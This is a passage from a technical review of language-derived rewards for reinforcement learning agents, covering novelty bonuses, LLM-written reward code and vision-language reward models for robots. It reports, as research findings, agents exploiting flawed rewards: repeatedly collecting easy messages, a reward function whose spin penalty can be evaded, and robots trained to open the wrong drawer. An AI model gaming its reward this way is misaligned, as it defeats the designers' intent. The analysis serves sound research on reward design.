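Mu and colleagues also tried giving a fixed reward for every message. Agents trained this way did worse than agents with no bonus, because they kept running into the nearest wall or door to collect the easiest message. Language therefore helped only when combined with a measure of novelty or difficulty. The researchers argue that reward-shaping methods such as LEARN would amount to this fixed reward in these tasks, which have no instruction to identify the useful messages, but they did not run LEARN.

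"Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions" (2022) tested whether the wording mattered by replacing every message with an arbitrary code. "Go to the red door" might become 1 and "go to the blue door" 2. The codes group states exactly as the messages do, but they don't show that both goals involve a door. L-NovelD did about as well with codes as with words. L-AMIGo scored 0.20 lower with codes, probably because its student could no longer transfer skills between similar goals.

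The researchers conclude that language helped mainly by grouping states, rather than through the finer relations between messages. This conclusion fits L-NovelD better than L-AMIGo, which lost about three quarters of its 0.27 advantage over AMIGo when the words were removed.

The two methods also differ in whether their bonuses fade as the agent explores. NovelD's bonus shrinks to zero as everything becomes familiar, and L-NovelD's should as well. AMIGo keeps rewarding the agent for new goals, and Zhang and colleagues object that the final policy may then not maximize the task reward. Campero and colleagues had reduced this risk by also rewarding the teacher when the student solves the task, and Mu and colleagues kept this rule. In one KeyCorridor task, L-AMIGo's teacher first proposed opening any door, then doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the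 ball, which was the task itself.

### Pretrained representations in 3D worlds

Most environments don't print messages, so Tam and colleagues used vision-language models (VLMs) as a substitute. These models are pretrained on captioned images and learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Two photographs of a bed from different angles should therefore get similar vectors, because people caption them similarly.

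"Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations" (2022) modifies an exploration method called Never Give Up (NGU). NGU stores a vector for each state the agent visits in an episode and gives a larger reward for a new state the further its vector is from the nearest stored ones. These vectors normally come from a network trained along with the agent. Lang-NGU instead uses a pretrained text model's vector for a caption of the scene. LSE-NGU uses a pretrained vision-language model's vector for the camera image, so it needs no captions. In both versions, the policy does not receive the captions or the pretrained vectors as input.

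Their tests used two simulated 3D environments:

- Playroom is a house with furniture and toys. The agent has 46 actions and gets an instruction to lift an object, put it on a bed or tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck hidden in one of several rooms.
- City is an area of 270 by 270 metres whose shops, parks and buildings change places in every episode. The agent has no task except to explore, and the score is the number of squares it visits on a 32-by-32 map.

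In Playroom, both new versions of NGU needed 50–70% less practice on lifting and putting tasks and 18–38% less on finding tasks, by the researchers' measure of sample efficiency. The table shows the results in City.

| What the agent used to judge novelty | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Vectors learned during training | 83 |
| Image model trained to classify objects | 111 |
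| VLM's image vectors (LSE-NGU) | 153–162 |
| Text model's caption vectors (Lang-NGU) | 225–241 |
| True position on the map | 346–539 |

The object classifier in the third row was included to test whether any pretrained image model would work. It helped somewhat in City and in the lifting and putting tasks, but made exploration worse in the finding task, where scenes contain many objects. Training on captions therefore seems to matter, although the classifier and the caption-trained models also learned from different image collections.

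### Captions that no longer match the scene

Tam and colleagues used a separate experiment to test whether captions help because of their meaning or merely because there are fewer captions than images. A network learned to caption what the agent saw, and the agent earned more the worse the network predicted the correct caption. In the control, the network had to predict captions that bore no relation to the scene:

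1. A fixed random network turned each image into a single number.
2. The researchers divided the range of these numbers into intervals and assigned one caption to each.
3. They chose the widths so that every caption appeared about as often as in the original experiment. A caption that had accounted for 5% of the agent's observations got an interval containing 5% of the numbers.

The control captions grouped images by accidental visual similarity. Agents with these captions learned the lifting task faster than agents with ordinary random network distillation, so having fewer categories helps even when they are meaningless. But they failed to learn the putting and finding tasks, which agents with the correct captions learned.

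L-NovelD kept most of its benefit when Mu and colleagues replaced the descriptions with arbitrary codes that preserved the groups of states. With mismatched captions, which used real words but destroyed those groups, the agent failed on the harder tasks. The benefit of a novelty bonus therefore depends mainly on which states share a description. The evidence from the finding task is a little weaker because the control used the same settings as the original method, which suggests that the researchers did not tune it separately.

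### Where the descriptions came from

In nearly all these experiments, a program with access to the environment's internal state generated the descriptions. Harrison and colleagues built a grammar from people's sentences, but the grammar generated the training sentences from the true state and action. BabyAI printed a message when the agent completed the matching action, and NetHack's programmers had written the MiniHack messages. Tam and colleagues' captions came from the simulator's record of the scene.

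Such descriptions are always true, apart from the errors that Harrison and colleagues added on purpose, and they tend to mark events that a programmer considered worth reporting. In one MiniHack task, the agent has to push boulders into a river to make a bridge, and the game prints "now you can cross it!" when it succeeds. The bonus for this message is close to a hand-written subgoal reward. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the gains would remain if the same scenes were described by a person or a captioning model that made mistakes and missed some events.

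Varied wording would be a particular problem for L-AMIGo because the student has to trigger the exact message. "Go to", "approach" and "arrive at" the door would be three different goals. Mu and colleagues had simplified the MiniHack messages by replacing numbers, removing random names and allowing at most 100 different messages per task. They left tests with noisier language to future work and warned that messages could also describe harmful behaviour, which the bonus would then encourage.

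Only the VLM's image vectors need no descriptions from the environment. In Playroom they worked about as well as captions, but in City the agent covered about a third less ground with them. They also depend on scenes that resemble photographs. Tam and colleagues expected that the VLM would need further training on suitable images before it could be used in environments such as Atari games. One of those games, Montezuma's Revenge, also prints no messages, so neither image vectors nor methods that rely on the environment's descriptions could be used there without extra work.

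## Retests of language rewards against stronger agents, 2023–2026

Between 2018 and 2020, two methods made large gains on Montezuma's Revenge without using language. From 2023, researchers tested language rewards against agents that already used one of these methods.

### Novelty as prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced random network distillation (RND), the novelty measure that NovelD later used. If f(s) is the list of numbers that the fixed random network outputs for a screen s, and f̂(s) is the predictor network's attempt to copy it, the bonus is the squared error:

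b(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Suppose the fixed network outputs (0.4, −1.0) for a new screen and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.6). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After many similar screens the predictor might output (0.35, −0.95), and the bonus falls to 0.005.

Earlier methods often rewarded the agent for failing to predict the next screen, which draws it toward anything random. Burda and colleagues built such an agent for comparison. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would see next. It learned to move back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points. RND avoids this because its predictor only has to reproduce a fixed function of the current screen.

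After about 2 billion frames, RND agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. Language might have fixed the agents' tendency to use keys too early. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the last two doors block the way out, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. The agents rarely did this because opening a door earns points at once.

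### Remembering states and returning to them

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the other method, and Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, developed it further. They argue that exploring agents forget how to reach promising places, or fail to get back there because they keep trying random actions on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states and repeats four steps:

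1. It picks a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the simulator to exactly that state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, mostly repeating the previous one so that the agent moves in a consistent direction.
4. It shrinks each new screen to a coarse grey image and groups identical images into a cell. It saves any new cell, and any better route to an old one.

The cells group states much as messages did in L-NovelD. Afterwards, a reinforcement learning agent trains on the best routes while the game randomly repeats some actions, so the agent learns a policy instead of a fixed sequence.

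This agent averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the previous best of 11,618. When the researchers defined the cells by room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A robot in a house can't restore a simulator, so they also trained a policy to return to saved states. That version averaged 97,728 points, though it also used the hand-defined cells.

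These scores don't show that the language in earlier agents was useless. Kaplan and colleagues' 2017 instruction-following agent scored 3,500 points after 60 million frames, while RND trained for about 33 times as long. Ecoffet and colleagues gave their best agents knowledge of the game in another form. But the earlier researchers had mostly compared language with little or no directed exploration. LEARN's baseline received only the task reward, and Kaplan and colleagues beat a score of 2,500, which plain PPO reaches with enough training. Their results therefore left open whether instructions help an agent that already seeks out new states.

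### Three rooms with a novelty bonus

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) added language rewards to a baseline of PPO with an RND bonus and tested them in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Room A2 is the first room, with the ladder, the skull and the key. Room A1 has laser gates that switch on and off in front of a gem. In room B3, the agent jumps between ropes, avoids a skull and takes a torch. The instructions came from players' advice on game forums.

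They built a new classifier from a pretrained text encoder, an image encoder and an object detector, and trained it on about 5,000 of the clips and descriptions collected for LEARN. They did not rerun LEARN or any other earlier system. The agent follows one sentence at a time, and the program moves to the next when the classifier's score for the current sentence passes a threshold.

The researchers also wrote simulated reward models that read the game's true state and compare the agent's path with correct ones:

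- The ideal model pays 1 when the agent has carried out a sentence completely and in the right order.
- The partial model also pays 0.5 when only the action or only the place is right. For "go down the ladder", pressing "down" somewhere else could be enough.
- The out-of-order model pays for partial matches too, and for later sentences before the agent has carried out the earlier ones.

Each agent trained ten times per room, for up to 20 million frames. The researchers report the area under the learning curve, which by their formula is roughly the share of training episodes the agent won. They also report a success rate, the share of training runs in which the agent reached the goal. All agents in the table use PPO.

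| Agent | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RND | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND + learned language reward | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| RND + ideal reward | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND + partial matches | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND + out-of-order matches | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 16.7% |

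An agent that had succeeded in every run performed much worse with the learned language reward. The ideal reward did slightly better than RND alone on average, but the whole gain came from room A1, and it did significantly worse in room A2. The forum's instructions send the player down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, whereas the RND agent had learned to jump straight to the rope. An instruction that describes a longer route than necessary can slow an agent down even when its completion is judged perfectly.

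In room A2, the researchers also gave the ideal reward to PPO without RND. This agent always reached the goal, while PPO alone never did, which fits LEARN's finding that language helps an agent that has no other guidance. PPO with the ideal reward scored 0.287, less than half of RND's 0.633. The paper's summary table lists the 0.287 among three-room averages, but it comes from room A2 alone.

Huang and colleagues write that language-rewarded agents learned faster than RND in room A1, which they call the easiest, but this is clearly true only of the ideal reward. The learned reward scored slightly less than RND alone and succeeded in 40% of its runs, and the partial model's small gain came with a 50% success rate. The room may also be harder than they suggest, since RND did worst there. The instructions advise waiting for the lasers to switch off, while a bonus for new states gives an agent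 little reason to stand still. Language may add most to a novelty bonus when the instructions advise waiting.

With the out-of-order model, the agent got stuck in room A2. The last instruction there is to walk through the door on the left, which is close to the starting point. The agent kept walking towards this door to collect the reward, although the door is locked and fetching the key takes a long detour down through the room and back.

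### Missing steps

People often leave out steps that seem obvious in instructions. Huang and colleagues simulated this in two ways and compared the agents' learning with their learning from complete instructions. Leaving out whole steps in the middle of a route did not slow learning significantly. The agent could work out the way from one rewarded point to the next by itself.

The other version removed all the actions and kept only the places, so "climb down the ladder and walk right on the conveyor belt" became something like "to the ladder, to the conveyor belt". Training then took longer and varied more between runs. Shortening the instructions therefore does little harm as long as the remaining sentences are precise.

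### Why partial matches might mislead the learner

The 2023 paper includes a mathematical account of the damage. It sorts all possible policies into those that reach the goal, those that only match part of the instruction, and those that earn nothing. Let P_G and P_L be the probabilities that the current policy belongs to the first and second groups, and G_G and G_L the average returns of those groups. The learner's value estimate then approaches

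Q = P_L × G_L + P_G × G_G

Early in training, complete successes are rare. If P_G is 0.001 and P_L is 0.3, and a complete run returns 5 and a partial one returns 1, then Q = 0.3 + 0.005. More than 98% of the value that the agent learns from comes from partial matches. Huang and colleagues rewrite the sum as

Q = c × G_L + (G_G − G_L) × P_G

where c is the share of policies that earn anything. They read the first term as a pull away from the goal and the second as the pull towards it. Higher pay for partial matches strengthens the first and weakens the second.

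The argument assumes that partially matching policies never reach the goal, that the agent's initial policy is drawn at random from all possible policies, and that the environment is deterministic. The experiments did not meet the last assumption, because the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. The argument also leaves out the RND bonus, although the paper's main comparison depends on it.

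Q here is also the average return of the whole policy, so it is the same for every action. A policy gradient learns from differences between actions, and equal values produce no change on average. The formula shows how little of the early reward comes from real success, but it does not prove that learning slows down, so the case against partial matches rests on the experiments. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, the researchers print a very similar proof and mark it as deprecated because a reviewer had found it problematic.

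### The same test with pretrained vision-language models

The learned reward of 2023 was a custom-built classifier. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, which they fine-tuned on each environment. They used it to rebuild two earlier methods, PixL2R and ELLM. The original PixL2R scored videos of a robot against a description, while the new version compares only the latest frame with the current instruction. The original ELLM used a language model to suggest goals and rewarded the agent for reaching them. The new variant, ELLM−, compares recent changes on the screen with instructions that people wrote beforehand.

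Both versions compute the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the agent's behaviour and for the instruction. The agent collects this similarity as a reward until the total for a sentence reaches 2.0, and the program then moves to the next sentence. The original PixL2R instead rewarded only the discounted change in its score. If a pose scored 0.5, an agent under the new scheme could collect the full 2.0 by holding it for four steps, whereas the original would have given almost no reward after the first step. The results are therefore more direct evidence about similarity rewards in this form than about potential-based ones.

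To find out what the similarity measures, the researchers altered correct pairs of clips and instructions:

- They played clips backwards.
- They negated instructions, so that the sentence told the agent not to do what the clip showed.
- They joined two clips and two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or of the sentences.
- They joined two instructions but showed only the first clip, or the other way round.

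None of the altered clips fulfils its instruction, but the models still gave them high scores, although the researchers had included similar altered pairs as negative examples in training. Nair and colleagues had done the same with reversed frames for LOReL. PixL2R is insensitive to order partly because of its design, since a single frame doesn't show what came before. Negation is a known weakness of language models of this period, and Huang and colleagues point out that vision-language models share it. An agent told to "avoid the skull" is therefore likely to be rewarded for touching it.

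During training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge received rewards all over the map, including for falling off cliffs.

### False positives against false negatives

To compare the two kinds of error directly, the researchers damaged a perfect reward model in two ways. In one version, x% of the subgoals gave no reward. In the other, every subgoal gave the correct reward, but x% of the locations on the map also gave a one-time reward of 0.1. The agents with false positives did worse.

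However, the two versions aren't equally damaged. With 10 subgoals worth 1 each and 1,000 locations, an x of 10 removes one reward of 1 in the first version but adds false rewards totalling 10 in the second, as much as all the real rewards combined. The 2023 rooms are better evidence. An RND agent with no language reward is the extreme case of false negatives, since it never gets one for a correct action, yet it beat the agents that were rewarded for partial matches. The researchers make this comparison in the 2024 appendix, which reprints the three-room averages but describes the partial model differently, as giving a small reward for coming near a target. It therefore isn't clear which of the two models produced the averages.

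Żołna and colleagues found in 2020 that false negatives did serious harm, but their agent's only reward came from the classifier. In the later tests, an agent that missed a language reward could still learn from the game's reward and the novelty bonus.

The 2024 paper replaces the earlier proof with one based on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, in which the auxiliary reward estimates the future reward from each state. The loss from using this estimate has an upper bound with two parts. One grows when the estimate is too low along the best path, and the other grows when it is too high along the agent's own path. If the estimate is never too high, the second part vanishes. If it is too high somewhere, the agent may keep going there, which adds to the error, and no simple bound is available. This matches how agents behave, but the lack of a bound does not prove that learning is slower.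 An estimate of zero everywhere is also never too high, yet it is no better than having no instruction.

### Paying once

Huang and colleagues proposed a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information) that changes how the program pays for a match. It uses the same CLIP model and works in two steps:

1. The program sets a threshold from the scores of known correct pairs. The agent earns 1 the first time its score for the current sentence passes the threshold, and the program moves to the next sentence.
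2. The program subtracts the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the model judged that sentence complete. If it saw "climb the ladder" in 30% of all steps, the reward drops from 1 to 0.7.

The second step reduces the pay for sentences that the model seems to recognise everywhere. The threshold should let at least 90% of correct pairs pass. (The paper's pseudo-code takes the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject most of them, but recall was about 95% or higher in the tests, so the experiments probably used the low end of the range.)

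The researchers tested their agents in Montezuma's Revenge, in a MiniGrid task of visiting objects in a given order, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The novelty bonus was DEIR, a newer method than RND. The score combines the success rates on all the instructions, and its scale differs between environments, so the numbers in the table can be compared only within a column.

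| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R, first step only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| PixL2R + DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI + DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM− with BiMI + DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

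Without BiMI, both language rewards did worse than plain PPO in MiniGrid and Crafter, and no better than PPO in Montezuma's Revenge. In MiniGrid, adding PixL2R to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

In the paper, BiMI improved on the unmodified language rewards by an average of 67% for PixL2R and 22% for ELLM−. Compared with a novelty bonus alone, BiMI did better in Montezuma's Revenge, by 53% with PixL2R and 60% with ELLM−. In MiniGrid the difference was within the variation between runs, and in Crafter all the language agents did worse than PPO with no bonus.

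### Scoring, data and the choice of task

The 2023 paper attributes the failures to compressing a sentence and a trajectory into a single number, rather than to the choice of language model or the quality of the data. The experiments support a narrower claim, since the ideal model also outputs a single number and it worked. The form of the reward did matter, because the simulated partial model had no data errors and still cut the average from 0.550 to 0.183. In MiniGrid, the first step of BiMI raised PixL2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2 with the same network and training data. Much of the damage came from repeatedly rewarding imperfect matches, which a designer can avoid.

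Poor reward models probably account for the gap between the partial model's 0.183 and the learned model's 0.069. When the researchers tested their best 2023 classifier, a third of the matches it found were wrong. The test results are all simple fractions, such as 40% and two thirds, so the test set was probably tiny. In 2024 they had only about 300 training pairs for Montezuma's Revenge, or about three for each of the game's 97 instructions. With so few examples, giving the reward only once did not help by itself, and the score stayed at about 0.14.

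More data would not have been enough in MiniGrid or Crafter, which each had 80,000 pairs. In MiniGrid, between 27% and 30% of the reported matches were still wrong, which the researchers attribute to its abstract shapes looking nothing like the pictures CLIP was trained on. In Crafter, only about 2% were wrong on test data, but those data came from expert play, and a learning agent reaches states that no expert visits. Bahdanau and colleagues had dealt with this by training AGILE's classifier on the agent's own behaviour, which Huang and colleagues considered to require too much computation for a large pretrained model.

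The results in Crafter depend heavily on the task. The agent had a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond, with no instruction for zombie attacks, and a better reward model would not fix instructions that do not suit the game. The agent also has to drink repeatedly to survive. BiMI gives less reward for frequent events, which is probably why its second step lowered scores in Crafter.

Montezuma's Revenge also suits novelty bonuses because dying only loses the agent time, new rooms usually mean progress, and the goal is the same in every episode. The researchers concede that language rewards may be worth using despite their errors where exploration is dangerous or the task consists of repeated actions. Their comparison also provides little evidence about tasks in which only the sentence specifies the goal. If a household robot is told to bring the red cup, a novelty bonus may lead it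 to every cup in the kitchen but gives it no reason to choose the red one.

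## Language models as a source of rewards, 2022–2026

The reward models in the retests still had to learn from sentences and clips that researchers had collected in each game. Large language models, which train on enormous collections of text to predict the next word, can often interpret an instruction, write a program or compare two outcomes for a task they have never trained on. From 2023, researchers applied them to three older ideas: translating a sentence into a reward function, scoring how well behaviour matches a sentence, and giving the agent descriptions as goals.

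### Reward code

The translation model for Cleanup World chose among reward functions that a programmer had listed, and learned to do so from commands paired with demonstrations. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 without such pairs. In response to a first prompt, the model describes the desired motion in English by filling in a template. In response to a second, it turns this description into code that sets the weights and targets of reward terms the researchers had already written. For example, one term is minus a weight times the distance between the robot's body height and a target height. With a weight of 2 and a target of 0.5 metres, a robot at 0.3 metres gets −0.4. A planner then uses a model of the robot to find the movements.

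In one test, a four-legged robot was told that it was late afternoon and that it should head towards the sunset. Following this instruction requires knowing that the sun sets in the west, which a parser trained on commands about rooms and chairs could not have learned. The researchers report that their system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% when the language model could only call ready-made skills. Without the English description, the model often rewarded an open drawer but gave no reward for moving the hand to the handle.

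People still had to write the reward terms and a template for each type of robot. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed terms by describing the environment to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes and letting it write reward functions freely from them. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these functions performed about as well as agents trained on expert-tuned rewards, or better. Users can also correct misunderstandings in words. When told to "lie down", a simulated four-legged robot learned to do so upside down, and one sentence of feedback led to a new reward function that fixed the problem.

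Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, added a search over reward functions:

1. A program extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables, and sends them to GPT-4 with a short description of the task.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
3. A separate agent trains on each function with PPO.
4. A fitness function, which comes with the benchmark, scores the trained agents. On the two-handed tasks it simply tests for success.
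5. The program sends GPT-4 the best function, with a summary of how the fitness and each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 new versions.

The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, so a single task could take 400 training runs. When GPT-4 was given only the fitness score, without the summary from the last step, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

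Eureka did at least as well as human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), including all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The headline result overstates this as outperforming the experts on 83% of tasks. The comparison favored the human rewards in one respect, because the researchers kept PPO settings that suited them, and favored Eureka in another, because it chose its reward functions by the same fitness measure that decided the final score.

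One of the reward functions printed in the paper is meant to penalise an object for spinning faster than 0.5, but the penalty, 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), shrinks as the speed rises. It is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.001 at 1.5, so the agent can avoid nearly all of the penalty by spinning the object faster. A search that judges a reward function only by the trained agent's score does not select against such a mistake if the score is good.

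Neither method uses potential-based shaping. Xie and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem in their opening sentence, but their model writes free-form rewards, and the Eureka function above pays the agent at every step for holding the object near its target orientation. The fitness function guards against reward exploitation instead, because a reward that the agent exploits should produce a low score. Where no fitness function exists, a person has to take its place. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid, and a person gave written corrections to its gait after each round. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the one from the automatic search, although the preferred gait was slightly slower.

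### Variables in place of predicates

In the Brown group's systems, a person could ask only for things that a programmer had written a test for, such as whether a block is in a room. A language model can write the missing tests. If the simulator records a chair's orientation, the model can write a test for whether the chair is upright. But it can't test anything that the simulator doesn't record, so a request for the warmest room still fails if no variable holds the temperature. The programmer's choice of variables therefore still limits what a person can ask for, though much less than a fixed set of tests did.

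Later methods have kept this dependence. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces Eureka's rounds with a tree search, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward functions. Both prompt the model to use relevant environment variables as inputs. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to write a function that measures progress. The prompt includes the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, as well as the test for success, that the object is within 0.07 units of the target.

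A physical robot must estimate these variables. Yu and colleagues used an object detector and a depth measurement to put a box around each object, and a printed marker to locate the table. Xie and colleagues estimated object positions from a segmentation model and a depth camera. In both cases, the reward code depends on the accuracy of these estimates. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) instead used a vision-language model to write reward programs for tasks with image observations.

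The search also takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that every call to the language model in a method like Eureka leads to thousands of training updates. Its own method rewrites the robot's control code after a single trial, which is faster and takes less computation. However, the paper notes that this method performs worse on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

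### Similarity and preferences

LEARN and PixL2R trained their matching networks on descriptions of behaviour in one environment. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) needs no such training. Its reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the current image and its vector for a sentence. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards, and simulated humanoids learned their tasks only with the largest publicly available one.

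Huang and colleagues' tests had shown how often a similarity score rewards the wrong behaviour. According to Müller and Kudenko's *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), Klissarov and colleagues also found in a 2025 comparison that similarity rewards matched the true objectives poorly. Reward code matched them better but needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. Rewards learned from a model's preferences worked best, although they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

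Choosing the better of two outcomes is easier for a language model than scoring each one. *Motif* (2023) used such preferences to compare messages from NetHack. Llama 2 70B preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helm to "It's solid stone" because a staircase may lead to progress. The exploration methods of Mu and colleagues would have rewarded both messages as long as they were new. However, the model has to know the game, and a smaller one, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

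*RL-VLM-F* (2024) works from images, so the environment doesn't have to print messages:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores images of what happened.
2. The program shows a vision-language model two of these images and a description of the goal. The model describes how well each image achieves the goal.
3. A second query turns this description into a label: the first image is better, the second is better, or neither.
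4. A small network learns to give every image a score r that agrees with the labels.
5. The agent trains on r as its reward, produces new images, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step treats the probability that image A is better than image B as exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). If both scores start at 0, the probability is 0.5. Training on a label that favours A raises r_A and lowers r_B, and when the scores reach 0.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.73. The large model judges only a sample of pairs, while the small network supplies the reward at every step. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks the model to rate images instead of comparing them, and includes tests on a real robot.

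Neither approach needs sentences paired with behaviour. But the learned score is the agent's whole objective, so a consistent mistake in the model's preferences changes what the agent learns to do.

### Potentials learned from preferences

Müller and Kudenko address this by using the same kind of preferences to learn a potential. They keep the environment's own reward of 1 for reaching the goal and add potential-based shaping with the potential

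Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 if the episode ends in s

Here σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. If the network scores an image of a closed drawer at 0 and one of a half-open drawer at 2, their potentials are 0.45 and 0.79.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward for success. The last step, from half open to fully open, gives a reward of 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. If the factor were 1.5, the agent would receive a negative reward for succeeding, 1 − 1.32 = −0.32. The best policy would be the same in theory, but the agent would take longer to find it.

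The definition also sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which Grześ's condition requires but LEARN's published formula did not do. Wrong preferences should therefore only slow learning, so the researchers could use a small, cheap model whose labels are less accurate. They report faster learning in two simulated robot environments, including Meta-World, where PixL2R was tested in 2020.

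This method works only if the environment can already detect success, whereas RL-VLM-F needs only a sentence describing the task. *World Potential Model* (2026) also turns pretrained knowledge into potentials, so the theorem is still in use. But the best-known methods for writing reward code and the current reward models for robots do not rely on it.

### Reward models for robots

By 2026 researchers were training vision-language models specifically to judge how well robots perform tasks. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started from large collections of robot recordings with instructions. Given a video of an episode and its instruction, the model outputs a progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

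Nearly all the recordings showed successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They paired successful videos with new instructions that the videos fulfilled only partly or not at all, and they cut videos short before the task was finished. PixL2R and LOReL had used similar negative examples in one environment at a time. Here the examples came from many robots, and a pipeline of language and vision-language models wrote and checked the new instructions. Without these examples, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

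The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 test episodes, slightly less than GPT-5 mini's 0.69 and the lowest of the 22 models tested. The errors varied a lot between robots and scenes. On recordings of one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points on average.

The researchers then used it to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings new to the model. They started from a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations and improved it with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

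| Source of the reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials per cell, the gap between RoboReward and the human judge is uncertain, but the improvement over the starting policy is large on both tasks. Nobody had to label examples of either task. The agents for Montezuma's Revenge could not have learned a new task without new labels, because their classifiers were trained only on that game.

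### Dependence on wording

Pretrained models can interpret far more sentences than the earlier parsers could, but their scores still depend on the instruction's wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,390 robot episodes, using several versions of the same instruction. In one case, a model gave the same video opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

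The table shows the share of episodes that a model scored as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and as a success (4 or 5) under another. Each of the three columns covers a separate set of episodes. In the last column, the rewording turns an action into a description of the finished state, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Changed sentence structure | Action or finished state |
|---|---|---|---|
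| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Models trained as reward models were the most consistent, which the researchers attribute to training on scored robot episodes. But the test episodes come from RoboReward's own benchmark. RoboReward was trained on different instructions but on recordings from the same collections, so the comparison favours it. The table measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gave every episode a 3 would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent but off by about one point on average.

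When asked to choose the best of 20 episodes, the less consistent models generally chose worse ones. Penalizing a small model during training for giving different scores to rewordings reduced its share of contradictory episodes from 20.0% to 5.7% in the hardest condition.

### The wrong drawer

The damage from false positives depends on what the agent does when it trains on the reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer when the one above it was already slightly open. They fine-tuned a policy separately with three rewards: the reward model from *Robometer* (2026), which estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an episode; RoboReward 8B; and the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the wrong one in 14.1%.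 The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Judged by success rate alone, both reward models appeared to work. Robometer also did well on the usual test of a reward model, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The average hid this problem because the robot achieved nothing in most failed episodes, and those failures are easy to recognise.

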